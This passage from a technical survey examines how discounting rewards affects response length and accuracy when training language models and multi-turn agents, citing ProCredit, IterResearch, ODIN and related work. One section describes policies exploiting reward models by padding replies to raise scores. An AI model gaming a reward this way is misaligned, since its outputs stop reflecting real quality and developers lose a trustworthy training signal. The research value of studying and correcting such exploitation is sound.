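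They suggest that too few tokens before the answer received a reward, so the model learned to undervalue intermediate steps. At γ = 0.99, a step 500 tokens before the end receives only 0.7% of the final reward, compared with 61% at γ = 0.999. Ayoub and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every token of a response the same discounted reward.

These runs show that discounting correctness can do serious damage, but they don't show that it made the responses shorter. The results table doesn't include response lengths, and counting "alternatively" doesn't help, because a longer response has more room for the word.

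The negative rewards may even have made the responses longer. At 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores about 1.95 and a wrong one about −9.53, so the average score is positive only if the model is right more than 83% of the time. Below that level, the discount favours longer responses. The model started at 50% on MATH-500, so many problems must have been below it. The discount also weakened the penalty for reaching the length limit. At γ = 0.999, the −10 penalty is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a point at the first token.

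### Tests with a learned reward

No published experiment appears to have measured how varying γ affects the length of single responses when the reward model is trained on people's preferences. This is probably partly because RLHF normally uses γ = 1. The self-feedback paper in the previous section compared two discounts, but on arithmetic accuracy rather than length.

The closest test dates from 2022 and used a very small model, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues trained it to continue film reviews as positively as possible. The reward came from a classifier trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They used PPO and their own variant, NLPO, and compared their standard γ of 0.95 with γ = 1.

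Training with PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.489 to 0.602 at γ = 0.95 and to 0.651 at γ = 1. Perplexity was 33.8 at γ = 0.95 and 41.0 at γ = 1. It measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and is lower for more natural text. With NLPO, the sentiment score was 0.611 at γ = 0.95 and 0.624 at γ = 1, and perplexity was 33.8 and 43.7. Ramamurthy and colleagues concluded that the discount made the language more natural while keeping sentiment about the same.

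For PPO, the discounted run made only 70% of the improvement in sentiment, so "about the same" overstates the similarity. Part of the difference may come from the KL penalty. At γ = 0.95, a token 45 steps before the end receives only a tenth of the classifier's score but the full penalty for its own departure from the original model. The discount therefore keeps early text closer to what the original GPT-2 would have written.

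This explanation is incomplete. With the paper's standard discount and no KL penalty, PPO reached a sentiment score of 0.838 at a perplexity of 41.9. The undiscounted run with the penalty produced text that was almost as unnatural, and its sentiment score improved much less, so it seems to have trained badly. That is a reason to consider a discount when training is noisy, at least for small models and short texts. But the main table gives only sentiment and perplexity, so the comparison doesn't show whether the discount affected length.

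### Shorter answers where longer ones score higher

To show that discounting makes a policy prefer short answers even when longer ones are better, an experiment needs a task on which longer answers score higher at γ = 1. It must also show that lowering γ makes answers shorter and worse.

Ayoub and colleagues report response lengths in their main results, but the longer answers were barely more accurate on GSM8K or MATH. The experiments therefore show that discounting can remove unnecessary text, but they did not test what happens when the text is necessary.

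Longer reasoning probably helped the models that Yeo and colleagues trained. Llama 3.1 8B scored above 70% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on long solutions and below 55% after fine-tuning on short ones, though the long and short solutions came from different models. In separate runs, a model with room for about 8,000 tokens did better than one with room for about 4,000. No response lengths are available for the runs that varied γ, however, so their loss of accuracy could come from poor credit for early steps, longer wrong answers, or reasoning that stopped too soon.

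The sweep on Qwen3 1.7B comes closest, because stronger discounting made its answers both shorter and less accurate. But it doesn't establish that the less accurate policy had a higher discounted reward. Suppose one policy is right 80% of the time with 300 reasoning tokens, and discounted training produces another that is right 76% of the time with 150. At γ = 0.999, their discounted rewards are 0.593 and 0.654, so training has produced the better policy under the discount. At γ = 0.9999, they are 0.776 and 0.749, so the policy with longer answers is better and training has failed to maximize the discounted reward.

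If γ makes the worse policy optimal, it has to be set closer to one, whereas a failure of training might be fixed by smaller updates or by letting the model learn long solutions first. Researchers could tell the two cases apart by evaluating both policies at the γ used in training, which requires only the length and correctness of each response.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that even a discount raised gradually to one is impractical for language models, because it suppresses a reward that arrives only at the end and because the reward's scale changes during training. The paper reports no experiment that tests this. The results on GSM8K and MATH show that a discount below one can work when responses are a few hundred tokens long, but nobody seems to have tested a rising discount on responses of 10,000 tokens, where it would suppress the reward far more.

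## Experiments that varied the discount for agents over many turns

An agent's trajectory can contain tens of thousands of tokens, so even a slight discount per token would leave the early tokens with almost no reward. Researchers who discount the final reward therefore usually do so per turn, where a turn consists of the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the result.

Trajectories are much shorter when measured in turns rather than tokens, but some researchers then use a much lower γ. At γ = 0.95 per turn, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.44 after 16 turns and 0.17 after 34. Easy and hard tasks average roughly 16 and 34 turns in the ProCredit study by Ma and colleagues, the most detailed experiment on the subject.

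### ProCredit with γ at 0.95 and at 1

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks across several apps. They used 90 training tasks, with eight attempts per task at each update and up to 50 turns per attempt, and tested on 168 other tasks. They repeated each training run three times.

An attempt succeeds if all of its executable checks pass at the end. Each check tests one fact, such as whether the wake-up alarm is set to 06:00. The final reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. ProCredit also runs the checks after every turn and adds a reward equal to half of any change in the fraction that pass, so the rewards for a successful attempt total 1.5.

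Each turn's advantage is the sum of two terms. The trajectory-level term compares the attempt's undiscounted total reward with those of the other attempts at the task and divides the difference by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. The turn-level term is the return from that turn onward, discounted by γ, minus the average of these returns over all turns of all attempts at the task.

The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed, with the standard deviation across runs. "All-success groups" are those in which all eight attempts succeeded.

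| Training method | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 in all-success groups only | 71.7 ± 3.8 | 73.6 ± 2.0 | 74.3 ± 3.0 |
| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GRPO | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |

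The discount lowered ProCredit's completion rate by 3, 10 and 13.5 percentage points at the three model sizes. At 9B and 35B, discounted ProCredit had a lower completion rate than plain GRPO, which doesn't use the progress rewards.

GiGPO also gives credit to individual turns, by comparing turns at which the same checks had passed. It received the same progress rewards. Raising γ from its default of 0.95 to 1 made no difference at 4B but increased completion by 5.5 points at 9B and 17.4 points at 35B. The harm from discounting is therefore not limited to ProCredit's formula.

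Each setting had only three runs, and the discounted ProCredit runs varied a lot. None of ProCredit's three gaps is individually significant at the 5% level in a t-test, but GiGPO's gaps at 9B and 35B are. The two algorithms' results also agree, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses at the larger sizes, though it could reasonably explain the results at 4B.

### What a turn that changes nothing costs

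Ma and colleagues state their length tax as a proposition about inserting a turn that doesn't change the environment. For any turn before the insertion, let D be the discounted value, at that turn, of all the rewards that arrive after the insertion. The inserted turn delays these rewards by one step, so D becomes γ·D and the earlier turn's return falls by (1 − γ)·D, which is 5% of D at γ = 0.95. Turns after the inserted one keep the same return.

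For example, an agent might complete a task in five turns by reading a list of alarms, changing the time of one, disabling two others and declaring the task finished. Each of the three changes passes one check and earns 0.167, and the last turn earns the final reward of 1. With γ = 0.95, the first turn's return is 1.266. Immediately rereading the list delays all of these rewards and lowers this return by 0.063. A useless turn just before the declaration delays only the final reward and lowers the return by 0.041.

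The proposition keeps the rest of the trajectory fixed, so it shows only that the discount lowers the reward with each additional turn, whether or not the turn is useful. Determining whether training removes useful turns requires evidence from trained models.

### Credit within successful groups

When every attempt in a group succeeds, the undiscounted totals are all equal, so the trajectory-level term is zero and only the turn-level term provides a signal. Ma and colleagues collected 119, 189 and 148 such groups while training the three discounted models, and averaged the turn-level credit within each attempt. The shortest attempt had the highest average in 94.1%, 94.2% and 91.9% of groups, respectively. When they rescored the same attempts at γ = 1, the shortest attempt had the highest average in 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5% of groups.

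If length made no difference, the shortest of eight attempts would rank first about 12.5% of the time. Two of the undiscounted shares are lower because extra turns can raise an attempt's average return. In the five-turn example, the average return at γ = 1 is 1.30. Reading the list twice raises it to 1.33 because the agent spends one more turn before receiving any of the reward. Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that undiscounted training produced trajectories about as long as GRPO's.

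The shares above 90% also follow almost entirely from arithmetic, because the attempts in a group earn equal total rewards and differ only in when the rewards arrive. The behaviour of the trained models is better evidence. With γ = 0.95, their trajectories were shorter than those of models trained with GRPO, by 9% at 4B and 20% at 9B.

A preference for the shortest success explains at most part of the loss, however. Discounting only the all-success groups caused no loss at 4B, a loss of 4.5 points at 9B (under half of the full loss) and a loss of 4.3 points at 35B (about a third). The rest appears only when the discount also applies to groups that contain failures.

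One possible reason is that the discount shrinks the difference between success and failure, as it does for long answers. At the start of a 34-turn task, a success is worth only 0.17 more than a failure, not counting the progress rewards.

The discount may also add noise. Suppose that all eight attempts at a task succeed in 34 turns, and ignore the progress rewards. At γ = 0.95, the return rises from 0.18 at the first turn to 1 at the last, with an average of 0.49. Every first turn has a turn-level advantage of −0.30 and every last turn has +0.51, although the attempts were equally good. These offsets cancel out over many samples, but in a small batch they lower the probability of whichever openings the policy sampled. This could explain why the discounted runs varied so much, but nobody has tested it.

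### Shorter trajectories on easy and hard tasks

Ma and colleagues sorted the test tasks into three levels of difficulty by how often the models trained with GRPO solved them. Each pair in the table lists the value at γ = 1 first, then the value at γ = 0.95.

| Model and difficulty | Mean turns | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, easy | 18.4 → 15.5 | 93.3 → 92.6 |
| 4B, medium | 23.9 → 20.2 | 73.8 → 69.0 |
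| 4B, hard | 33.7 → 29.3 | 20.2 → 17.9 |
| 9B, easy | 16.4 → 14.0 | 95.2 → 88.6 |
| 9B, medium | 21.5 → 18.0 | 78.7 → 64.8 |
| 9B, hard | 31.2 → 24.1 | 19.4 → 9.8 |

For the 9B model, the discount shortened the average hard task by seven turns and halved the success rate. Ma and colleagues conclude that medium and hard tasks need more turns and that discounting removes some of those they require. On easy tasks, the 4B model's success rate barely changed but the 9B model's fell by 6.6 points, though they describe success on these tasks as almost unchanged.

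On medium tasks, both models used about 16% fewer turns, but the 4B model lost 4.8 points and the 9B model lost 13.9, so the amount of shortening doesn't explain the losses by itself. The 9B model may have dropped more useful turns, or the discount may have damaged its training in some other way. The averages also include failed attempts, so an agent that wrongly declares it has finished lowers both the turn count and the success rate.

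These figures allow a rough version of the check suggested in the previous section, comparing both policies at the γ used in training. Multiplying each success rate by 0.95 to the power of the mean number of turns approximates the discounted final reward. On hard tasks at 9B, this is 0.039 for the policy trained at γ = 1 and 0.028 for the one trained at γ = 0.95, so the discounted policy seems to do worse even by the measure that favours short trajectories. Also at 9B, the discounted policy does better on easy tasks (0.432 against 0.410), and the two are nearly equal on medium tasks. At 4B, the discounted policy scores higher at all three difficulty levels.

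The calculation leaves out the progress rewards, and it uses the average length of all attempts because the lengths of the successful ones are unknown. If it is roughly right, the discount does not make the 9B model's worse performance on hard tasks worthwhile. The model may have learned to be brief on easy tasks, where brevity increases the reward, and then become brief on hard tasks too. Discounting the reward for a mathematics answer likewise made models brief in places where every token mattered.

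The experiment has other limits as a test of discounting. Every discounted run included progress rewards, so none shows the effect of γ = 0.95 with only a final reward. Discounting the progress rewards also gives the agent a reason to make its first change early, perhaps before it has looked up what to change. Ma and colleagues point out that ProCredit's two terms have the same objective only at γ = 1. At γ = 0.95, the trajectory-level term gives a long success as much credit as a short one, while the turn-level term gives it less. A method that discounted both terms could do better or worse. No run used a γ between 0.95 and 1.

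### A game in which fewer turns means better play

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) describe a set of training environments for agents and use one of them to argue for discounting. The agent must guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learns whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time.

Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters at several values of γ. Lower values shortened the games and brought the average close to 5.6 turns, which the researchers take as the optimum because log₂(50) is about 5.6. But if a correct guess ends the game, perfect binary search averages 4.86 guesses and never takes more than six, so an agent that averages 5.6 is close to optimal but still slightly worse.

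The number-guessing game suits discounting unusually well. An agent that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on in order eventually finds the number, so at γ = 1 it earns the same reward as one that searches well, if the turn limit allows it to finish. To shorten the game, an agent has to get more information from each guess, which can't make it less likely to win. On AppWorld, by contrast, an agent can shorten its trajectory by skipping a lookup and acting on a guess that may be wrong.

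### Research agents with a mild discount

In *IterResearch*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. In each round, the agent rewrites a report of what it has found, then calls a tool or answers. A language model judges whether the answer is correct. If it is, round t of a trajectory with T rounds receives a reward of γ^(T−t), with γ = 0.995.

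In their illustration, the third round receives 0.990 in a trajectory of 5 rounds and 0.918 in one of 20. At ProCredit's γ of 0.95, those values would be 0.903 and 0.418.

The comparison run used GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, without the discount. It averaged 19.13 turns per question, and the discounted run averaged 18.04, which is 5.7% fewer. Before reinforcement learning, the model had averaged 16.45. The average therefore rose in both runs, but the increase was about two-fifths smaller with the discount.

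Average accuracy over six tests was 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without it. Most of this gain comes from Xbench-DeepSearch, where accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Over the other five tests, the average gain was only 0.2 points. Accuracy rose slightly on two, stayed at 39.6% on a third, and fell from 38.3% to 37.3% on BrowseComp and from 45.6% to 45.2% on its Chinese version. Chen and colleagues describe the discounted method as maintaining or improving accuracy, which is fair for the average but not for every test. They don't report how much results varied between training runs, so the safest conclusion is that a mild discount saved about one turn per question without clearly reducing accuracy.

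BrowseComp needs the longest searches of the six tests, so a small loss there is what the discounting bias would predict, but one result is weak evidence. Training also stopped every trajectory at 32 rounds, so the discount never reduced a reward by more than about 15%. When Chen and colleagues let the trained agent take up to 2,048 rounds on part of BrowseComp, it used about 80 on average. Over 80 rounds, γ = 0.995 would leave 67% of the reward and γ = 0.95 would leave less than 2%. The experiment doesn't show how well either discount would work in training on such long searches.

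The choice of training questions may also have protected the agent from length bias. Chen and colleagues divide rewards by their standard deviation, which in GRPO can turn a tiny discount into a strong preference for short answers when every answer in a group is correct. But they kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in one to three of five trials. With 16 attempts per question, a fully correct group would have been rare, at least early in training.

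Moonshot AI also used a discount to train its commercial research agent, *Kimi-Researcher* (2025). It multiplied the reward at step i of a correct trajectory by γ^(T−i) to encourage shorter exploration. The agent takes 23 steps on average, and training raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, from 8.6% to 26.9%. Moonshot AI reports neither the value of γ nor a comparison without the discount. Over 23 steps, a γ of 0.995 would leave 89% of the reward, and a γ of 0.95 only 31%. The agent improved greatly with a discount, but the discount's effect can't be estimated from these results.

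Moonshot AI applies the discount only to correct trajectories. This makes no difference if failed trajectories score zero, but if they score below zero, it prevents the agent from improving its score by delaying a failure. Moonshot AI also reports that better management of the agent's memory led to 30% more iterations and higher performance. The extra turns were useful in that case, even though the discount reduces the reward for taking them.

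### The argument about group-based methods

Ma and colleagues cite two earlier works as arguing that a discount factor γ below one is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. They contrast this with GiGPO, which uses 0.95 without testing that choice. The two earlier works don't support γ = 1 in quite the way Ma and colleagues describe.

Liu and colleagues say that the usual form of GRPO can't use a discount because it treats the whole interaction as one action. They consider this a defect because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. They instead treat each turn as an action and train with REINFORCE, normalizing the returns over the whole batch, which works with any discount factor γ.

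Their claim that discounting is incompatible with GRPO is also too broad. A developer can discount the rewards before GRPO compares them, and Chen and colleagues do much the same with GSPO, round by round. A better reason for caution is that discounting strongly favors short outputs when every output in a group is correct.

The other work that Ma and colleagues cite is *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025). Its evidence is a search over settings for PPO, which isn't a group-based method, and it makes no argument about discounting with group-based methods. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on TextWorld, a text adventure in which the agent moves between rooms and handles objects. With the other settings equal, the model completed 78% of 100 test games at γ = 1 and 66% at γ = 0.99.

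This result is weak evidence for γ = 1. The 12-point difference in success rate is a little under two standard errors, even before allowing for variation between training runs, and halving the weight of the KL penalty lowered the success rate by the same amount. Wang and Ammanabrolu also apply γ to each token. A γ of 0.99 per token discounts the reward more than a γ of 0.95 per turn when a turn has six or more tokens, so the two values aren't comparable.

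### Why the discount hurt one agent and not another

The most obvious difference between the experiments is the strength of the discount. At γ = 0.95, ten extra turns are worth taking only if they multiply the chance of success by at least 1.67, whereas at γ = 0.995 a factor of 1.05 is enough. In a task that takes 30 turns, an agent has many chances to drop a turn for a small gain in discounted reward, and some of those turns will matter to whether it succeeds. The number game is short enough that even a fairly low γ leaves a useful reward at the first turn.

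Whether the dropped turns were needed probably matters as much. In the number game, better play makes them unnecessary. The research agent dropped one turn in eighteen with little change in accuracy, so it probably didn't need most of them. On AppWorld, the falling success rates suggest some were needed, but Ma and colleagues don't report which turns disappeared.

An agent that doesn't yet know where things are benefits from more turns than the shortest solution takes. The TextWorld games that Wang and Ammanabrolu used for their search can be solved in four steps. In another experiment on these games, they raised the limit from 6 steps to 16, and the trained agent's success rate rose from 55% to 88%. Some developers use a step limit in place of a discount, and these results show that a limit that is too tight can also lower accuracy.

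These explanations fit the results, but no experiment has distinguished between them. The agents in ProCredit and IterResearch differ in their tasks, rewards, algorithms and starting points as well as in γ. Chen and colleagues first trained their model on 110,000 example trajectories, whereas Ma and colleagues began reinforcement learning directly from the base models. Encouraging shorter trajectories may be safer when a model already knows how to do a task than when it is still learning, but this is also a guess. No one knows why the loss in ProCredit grew with model size either.

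Running ProCredit at γ = 0.995, with nothing else changed, would show how much of the damage came from the strength of the discount. A run without progress rewards, and with γ in both terms or in neither, would show how much came from the design. AppWorld has a reference solution for every task, so researchers could check whether the shortened trajectories skip information that the solution uses. They would also need to count tokens, in case the agent took fewer but longer turns.

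## Length exploitation of reward models, and why discounting is a poor cure

A policy trained on people's preferences often learns to write longer answers that are no better, whereas a discounted policy tends towards answers that are too short. This usually happens because the reward model scores a long answer above a short one of the same quality. Raising the score through added length is called length exploitation. A discount factor γ below one favours short answers when scores are positive, so it may look like a remedy.

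### Early evidence

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gain from PPO came from length. Using Llama models with 7 billion parameters, they trained a reward model and then a policy for each of three sets of preference data: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

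One study sorted the outputs from before and after PPO into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average scores within each bin. Scores would rise within the bins if the policy had learned to write better answers, but if it had only learned to write longer ones, those averages would stay the same and its outputs would shift into the longer bins, which score higher.

| Preference data | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate of PPO over the original model | Win rate with a length-only reward |
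|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough figure, because few bins contained outputs from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the average length at 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%. On Stack, the original outputs were already close to the length limit, so the policy could gain less reward from longer outputs.

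The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and gave its highest score at a chosen target. In comparisons judged by language models that imitate human annotators, the results did about as well as those of ordinary PPO. A bias towards long text in these judges may explain part of this result, but not all of it. Picking the longest of eight outputs from the original WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. The content that the length-only policy added, and not only its length, must therefore have helped it in the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive filler and so led the policy to write more descriptively.

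The preference data were only mildly skewed toward longer answers, which were preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models exaggerated this skew. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Most comparisons were hard for the reward models to learn, and the easy ones were mostly those in which the longer answer was preferred.

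In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found weaker correlations between reward and length, from 0.18 to 0.39, in three reward models for helpful and harmless dialogue. To reduce them, they trained a second, much smaller reward model and added noise to its input so that it could learn little except length. The two models predicted preferences together during training, which put less pressure on the main model to learn about length, and the small one was then discarded. The correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.30. For a policy based on Alpaca, ordinary PPO raised the average length from 513 tokens to 689, while PPO with the corrected reward model raised it to 586. Human judges favoured the corrected version 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

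Shen and colleagues also trained a policy, with and without a KL penalty, to summarize posts. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the penalty and 220 without it, and the longer ones won only 42% of comparisons. The KL penalty therefore limits length exploitation, much as it limits how far a discount can shift a policy.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, or heads, whose sum predicts which response people prefer. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other not to. The researchers drop the length head before reinforcement learning because its only purpose is to absorb the length bias.

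The *ODIN* reward model was trained on 22,065 comparisons of assistant replies. In the test data, people preferred the longer reply in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model chose correctly in 86.8% of those pairs but in only 39.3% of the rest. *ODIN* chose correctly in 82.4% and 45.4%, respectively. Its overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower than the ordinary model's, and the correlation between score and length fell to −0.03.

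The accuracies show that much of the length bias remains despite the near-zero correlation. They imply that the ordinary reward model scored the longer reply higher about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, both more often than people preferred it. The accuracies are more relevant to GRPO because they compare two replies to the same prompt, whereas the correlation pools replies to many different prompts. The correction still helped the policies, as human raters preferred those trained with ODIN at roughly equal average lengths.

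### Newer reward models err in both directions

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, where a program can confirm that a longer answer is still correct. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded correct answer (477 words on average), all generated for the test. A reward model with no length bias should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

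All five models failed this test, but in different directions. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, could barely tell correct from wrong answers of similar length but usually chose the padded correct answer. Several newer models penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long text, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect.

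They also propose a repair that needs no retraining. They average the network's internal activations over padded answers and over concise ones, use the difference as the direction that represents length, and remove that component before the network computes a score. On a broad set of test prompts, this cut the older model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It slightly raised the correlation for one of the newer models, as intended for a model that scores long answers too low. Average accuracy on the same prompts fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

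A reward model that overcorrects on mathematics can still be exploited through length in conversation. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. Each cell in the table gives the score from a language-model judge, then the average number of tokens. "Rescaling" is the paper's own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling.

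| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6; 1,139 | 85.8; 2,374 | 85.9; 1,377 |
| Qwen3 4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1; 737 | 33.9; 1,993 | 44.1; 859 |
| Qwen3 8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2; 1,171 | 90.6; 2,343 | 92.8; 1,178 |
| Qwen3 8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2; 778 | 53.5; 1,670 | 55.8; 765 |

GRPO made replies about twice as long or longer. It raised scores on Arena-Hard, but the rescaled policies scored at least as well with about half as many tokens. On AlpacaEval, the smaller model's replies became 2.7 times as long and got worse. The reward model gives lower scores to padded mathematics answers but appears to have encouraged padding in chat, so the direction of its error depends on the kind of prompt.

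### An error in the score and an error in the objective

GRPO usually has no discount, so the chat results show length exploitation at γ = 1. Removing a discount can't fix the exploitation, because the error is in the reward model's score, R. The discounting bias comes from how the algorithm uses that score, so it would remain even if the reward model were perfect.

The difference is clear with a verifier. Padding a correct answer doesn't raise its reward, but a discount still lowers the reward with each extra token. Answers may also grow under a verifier because longer reasoning is more often right, but that isn't length exploitation, since the extra text improves the answer.

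When scores are positive, a discount factor γ below one favors shorter responses. This works against the bias of a reward model that overrates length, but it adds to the bias of one that underrates length, as several did on mathematics.

### Whether the two errors can cancel

Suppose that a reward model gives a reply the score q + bL, where q reflects its content, L is its length in tokens and b is the bonus that the reward model wrongly gives for each token. With a discount, the reply is worth

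γ^L·(q + bL).

An extra token adds b to the score but also costs a fraction ln(1/γ) of the whole score. The gain and the loss are equal when b = ln(1/γ)·(q + bL), which gives the length with the highest discounted value:

L* = 1/ln(1/γ) − q/b.

With b = 0.002, q = 0.5 and γ = 0.999, L* is 999.5 − 250, or about 750 tokens. Without a discount, the score rises with every token, so the highest-scoring reply fills the length limit. The discount therefore stops the growth in length, and a developer who watched only the average length might think it had fixed the reward model.

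Near L* the errors almost cancel. Between about 610 and 890 tokens, the discounted value stays within roughly 1% of its maximum, so replies with the same content but different lengths receive nearly the same value. Below that range the bonus for length is stronger than the discount, and above it the discount is stronger.

Where this range falls depends on the reward model's scale. Adding 1 to every score changes q from 0.5 to 1.5 and moves the peak from 750 tokens to about 250. As shown earlier, preference data can't determine the constant added to the scores, so two reward models that agree on every comparison could lead to replies that differ threefold in length.

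Under this formula, the optimal length is also shorter when the content is better. With the other values unchanged, the peak is at about 500 tokens when q is 1.0 and at about 1,250 when q is −0.5. The score at the peak is always b/ln(1/γ), which is about 2.0 here, so a policy writes until its score reaches that value, and the worse its content, the more padding it needs to get there.

The formula has no term for how much text a question needs. Suppose one question takes 100 tokens to answer, after which q is 0.5. The reply with the highest discounted score has 750 tokens, 650 of them padding. Another question takes 2,000 tokens, and an incomplete answer to it earns only the bonus of 0.002 per token. A complete answer has a discounted value of 0.608, but an incomplete one of 1,000 tokens has 0.735. The same γ therefore favors padding the easy answer and stopping halfway through the hard one.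 With no discount and a limit above 2,000 tokens, the policy would pad both replies but would finish them.

### A tuned discount as a length control

The best counterargument is that a developer can control the reward model's error without understanding it. The developer can lower γ, a single number, until replies reach a sensible average length, and then check their quality. Ayoub and colleagues tuned γ this way with rewards from a verifier and shortened answers with little loss of accuracy.

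When a verifier supplies the reward, a drop in training accuracy shows that the discount has become too strong. A reward model's average score can't show this, because it should fall as the policy stops padding and also falls if the replies get worse. The developer therefore needs people or a separate judge to compare replies of similar length. Other length controls have the same problem, so it is a reason to avoid discounting only if another control is less likely to do damage.

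The average length can also look right while individual replies are much too long or too short, because the best length under discounting depends on how generously the reward model scores each prompt. With b = 0.002 and q = 0.5, setting γ to about 0.9982 gives a best length of 300 tokens. The same γ gives 100 tokens for a prompt where q is 0.9, and 500 where q is 0.1.

#### Subtracting a penalty for each token

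An explicit per-token penalty changes the score from R to R − αL. For the reward model above, setting α equal to b leaves q at every length. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change the penalty, so it avoids the discount's most serious problem.

Unlike a discount, a per-token length penalty α works only if it closely matches b, the reward model's bias per token. If α is slightly too low, at 0.0019, the score still rises with each token and the best reply fills the limit. If α is slightly too high, at 0.0021, the best reply is as short as its content allows. A discount at least gives a length between these extremes. A KL penalty would soften the effect, but the right α may also change during training, because the policy's outputs change and the reward model's error may differ on the new ones.

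Experiments with length penalties have had mixed results. When Singhal and colleagues added one, PPO did not increase the reward on WebGPT or Stack. On RLCD, replies shortened from 94 tokens to 72, but won only 44% of comparisons with those of ordinary PPO. Chen, Zhu and colleagues had more success with a fixed α, which improved the judged quality of replies at a given length, though less than correcting the reward model did.

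Li, Lou and colleagues found that adding a length term to the reward reduced task performance at every weight they tried. They argue that a policy can collect the bonus for brevity by giving a short, worthless answer. Multiplying the reward by a length factor removes this shortcut, because a worthless answer still gets no reward. This supports one feature of the discount, which also multiplies the reward.

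#### Rescaling by the average length of the group

Group Relative Reward Rescaling replaces γ^L with a different factor:

R × 1 / (1 + α·L/L̄),

where L̄ is the average length of the sampled responses to that prompt. With α = 0.33, the value that Li, Lou and colleagues chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. Doubling the length from the average therefore costs a fifth of the remaining reward, whether the average is 200 tokens or 10,000. At γ = 0.999, going from 200 tokens to 400 costs 18% of the remaining reward, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 costs practically all of it.

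The difference matters most on hard problems, which need long answers. Li, Lou and colleagues trained a reasoning model in several ways and tested it on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO scored 41.0% with an average of 12,885 tokens. A fixed limit of 8,000 tokens in training lowered the score to 34.8%, and a limit of 4,000 to 32.5%. With rescaling, the model scored 44.0% using 8,760 tokens. They didn't test a discount, but a fixed γ has the same defect as a fixed limit because it allows the same length for every problem.

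Two precautions would also help a developer who discounts. Li, Lou and colleagues discard groups in which every response earns the maximum reward, because GRPO would magnify small differences in length within them. For chat, they subtract the reward model's score for a reference reply from its score for each reply to the same prompt, then convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ. Any constant that the reward model adds to all replies to a prompt then cancels, and no score is negative.

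Even with scores on this scale, discounting wouldn't produce sensible lengths. If each token adds 0.002 to the raw score and γ is 0.999, the discounted reward is highest at the length where the reply scores the same as the reference. A policy therefore stops early if its content is better than the reference reply's, and keeps writing until its score catches up if its content is worse.

#### Correcting the reward model

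The most direct remedy is to correct the score, as ODIN, Shen and colleagues, and Fein and colleagues do. A correction can distinguish a long reply with useful content from a padded one, which γ^L can't do because it depends on length alone. Existing corrections are imperfect. ODIN retains some preference for long replies, and the newer models overcorrect. Corrections also need data that suit the prompts. Fein and colleagues, for example, built a new correction for chat prompts instead of reusing the one they had derived from mathematics.

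In a test that ranked 64 candidate replies to each chat prompt by score, that correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. It worked better than an existing method that adjusts for length the same way on every prompt, which is some evidence against any uniform adjustment, including a discount.

Correcting the reward model and then using γ = 1 seems the best starting point when quality is the goal. If replies are still longer than the developer wants to pay for, a length control that adapts to each prompt can shorten them. A tuned γ is easier to add than either, and may be good enough when all the replies are short and need similar lengths. However, it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

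### Dividing each response's loss by its length

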